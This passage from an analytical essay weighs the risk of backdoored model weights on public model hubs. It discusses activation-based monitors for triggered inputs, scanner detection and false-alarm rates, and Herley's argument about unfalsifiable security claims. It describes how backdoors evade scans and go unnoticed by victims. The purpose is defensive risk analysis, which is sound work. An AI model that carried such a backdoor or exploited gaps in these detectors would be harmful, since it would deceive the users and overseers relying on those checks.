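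Other tools work while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity distinguished triggered inputs from normal ones almost perfectly, in models that researchers had deliberately backdoored. This gives some support to Mada's argument that defenders should watch that activity. Such a monitor would lower e for the company that installed it, but it would not reveal a backdoor until the trigger occurred.

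False alarms make it hard to use any of these detectors on a whole hub. Zero false alarms in 13 clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 21%. Suppose the rate is only 1%, and ten models out of 100,000 have backdoors. A scanner that catches 88% of backdoored models would flag about nine of them along with about 1,000 clean models, and somebody would have to investigate them all.

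These figures suggest that d is low. If researchers had run Microsoft's scanner on one model in ten, d would be about 9% for a backdoor like those in its tests. For a backdoor like those in the 18 models the scanner missed, d would be close to zero no matter how many models they scanned. The first two rows of the table on silence are therefore more realistic than the last, and the lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that no weight backdoor exists.

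### Claims that no observation can refute

People who predict that attackers will use weight backdoors some day have a similar problem, because nothing that happens can disprove the prediction. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, shows that this is true of any prediction of harm that has no deadline. He had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't disprove the claim that someone will guess it, because they may do so next year.

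Herley also criticises the habit of assuming that attackers will do whatever they can, quoting a textbook that says they "can (and will) use any means they can". People often defend the habit by saying that many computer attacks cost almost nothing. Uploading a model does, but finding and exploiting the victims may not, so the defence fails for exactly the attackers Florêncio and Herley had in mind.

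According to Herley, security advice tends to accumulate because a new attack can always justify another precaution, but no observation can show that a precaution is unnecessary. The advice on downloading models already includes checking the account name, reading the template, pinning the version and monitoring the model's internal activity, and some vendors would add a certificate or a scanner. Each may be sensible, but a company with limited time can't tell from the demonstrations which to do first, because that depends on how often each attack succeeds.

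A single counterexample can refute a claim that something is safe. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories should. By this standard, an uploaded backdoor that passes a hub's scans is useful because it refutes the claim that passing them makes a model safe. A single case would also refute the sceptic's claim that nobody would ever rely on a stranger's model. A more careful sceptic would claim that c is below one in a thousand, which a study with enough developers could test.

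Someone who expects attacks could make the prediction testable by adding a date. But Herley assumes that people recognise harm when it happens, and the victim of a weight backdoor may see only a wrong answer. A useful prediction would therefore be about something outsiders can observe, for example that by the end of 2028 an independent investigator will confirm that someone hid a backdoor in a public model's weights intending to use it. If no such case is confirmed by then, believers should lower their estimate, but only as much as the detectors of the time justify.

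Whether the demonstrations exaggerate or understate the risk depends mostly on how people choose a model. They exaggerate it only if people very rarely choose copies from unknown accounts. The later steps do little to reduce the risk, since most of the developers who used the code-writing tool accepted the planted flaws. The demonstrations understate the risk only if an attacker can avoid competing with other models to be chosen, either by taking over an address that people and programs already use or by fitting a model to one organisation's needs.
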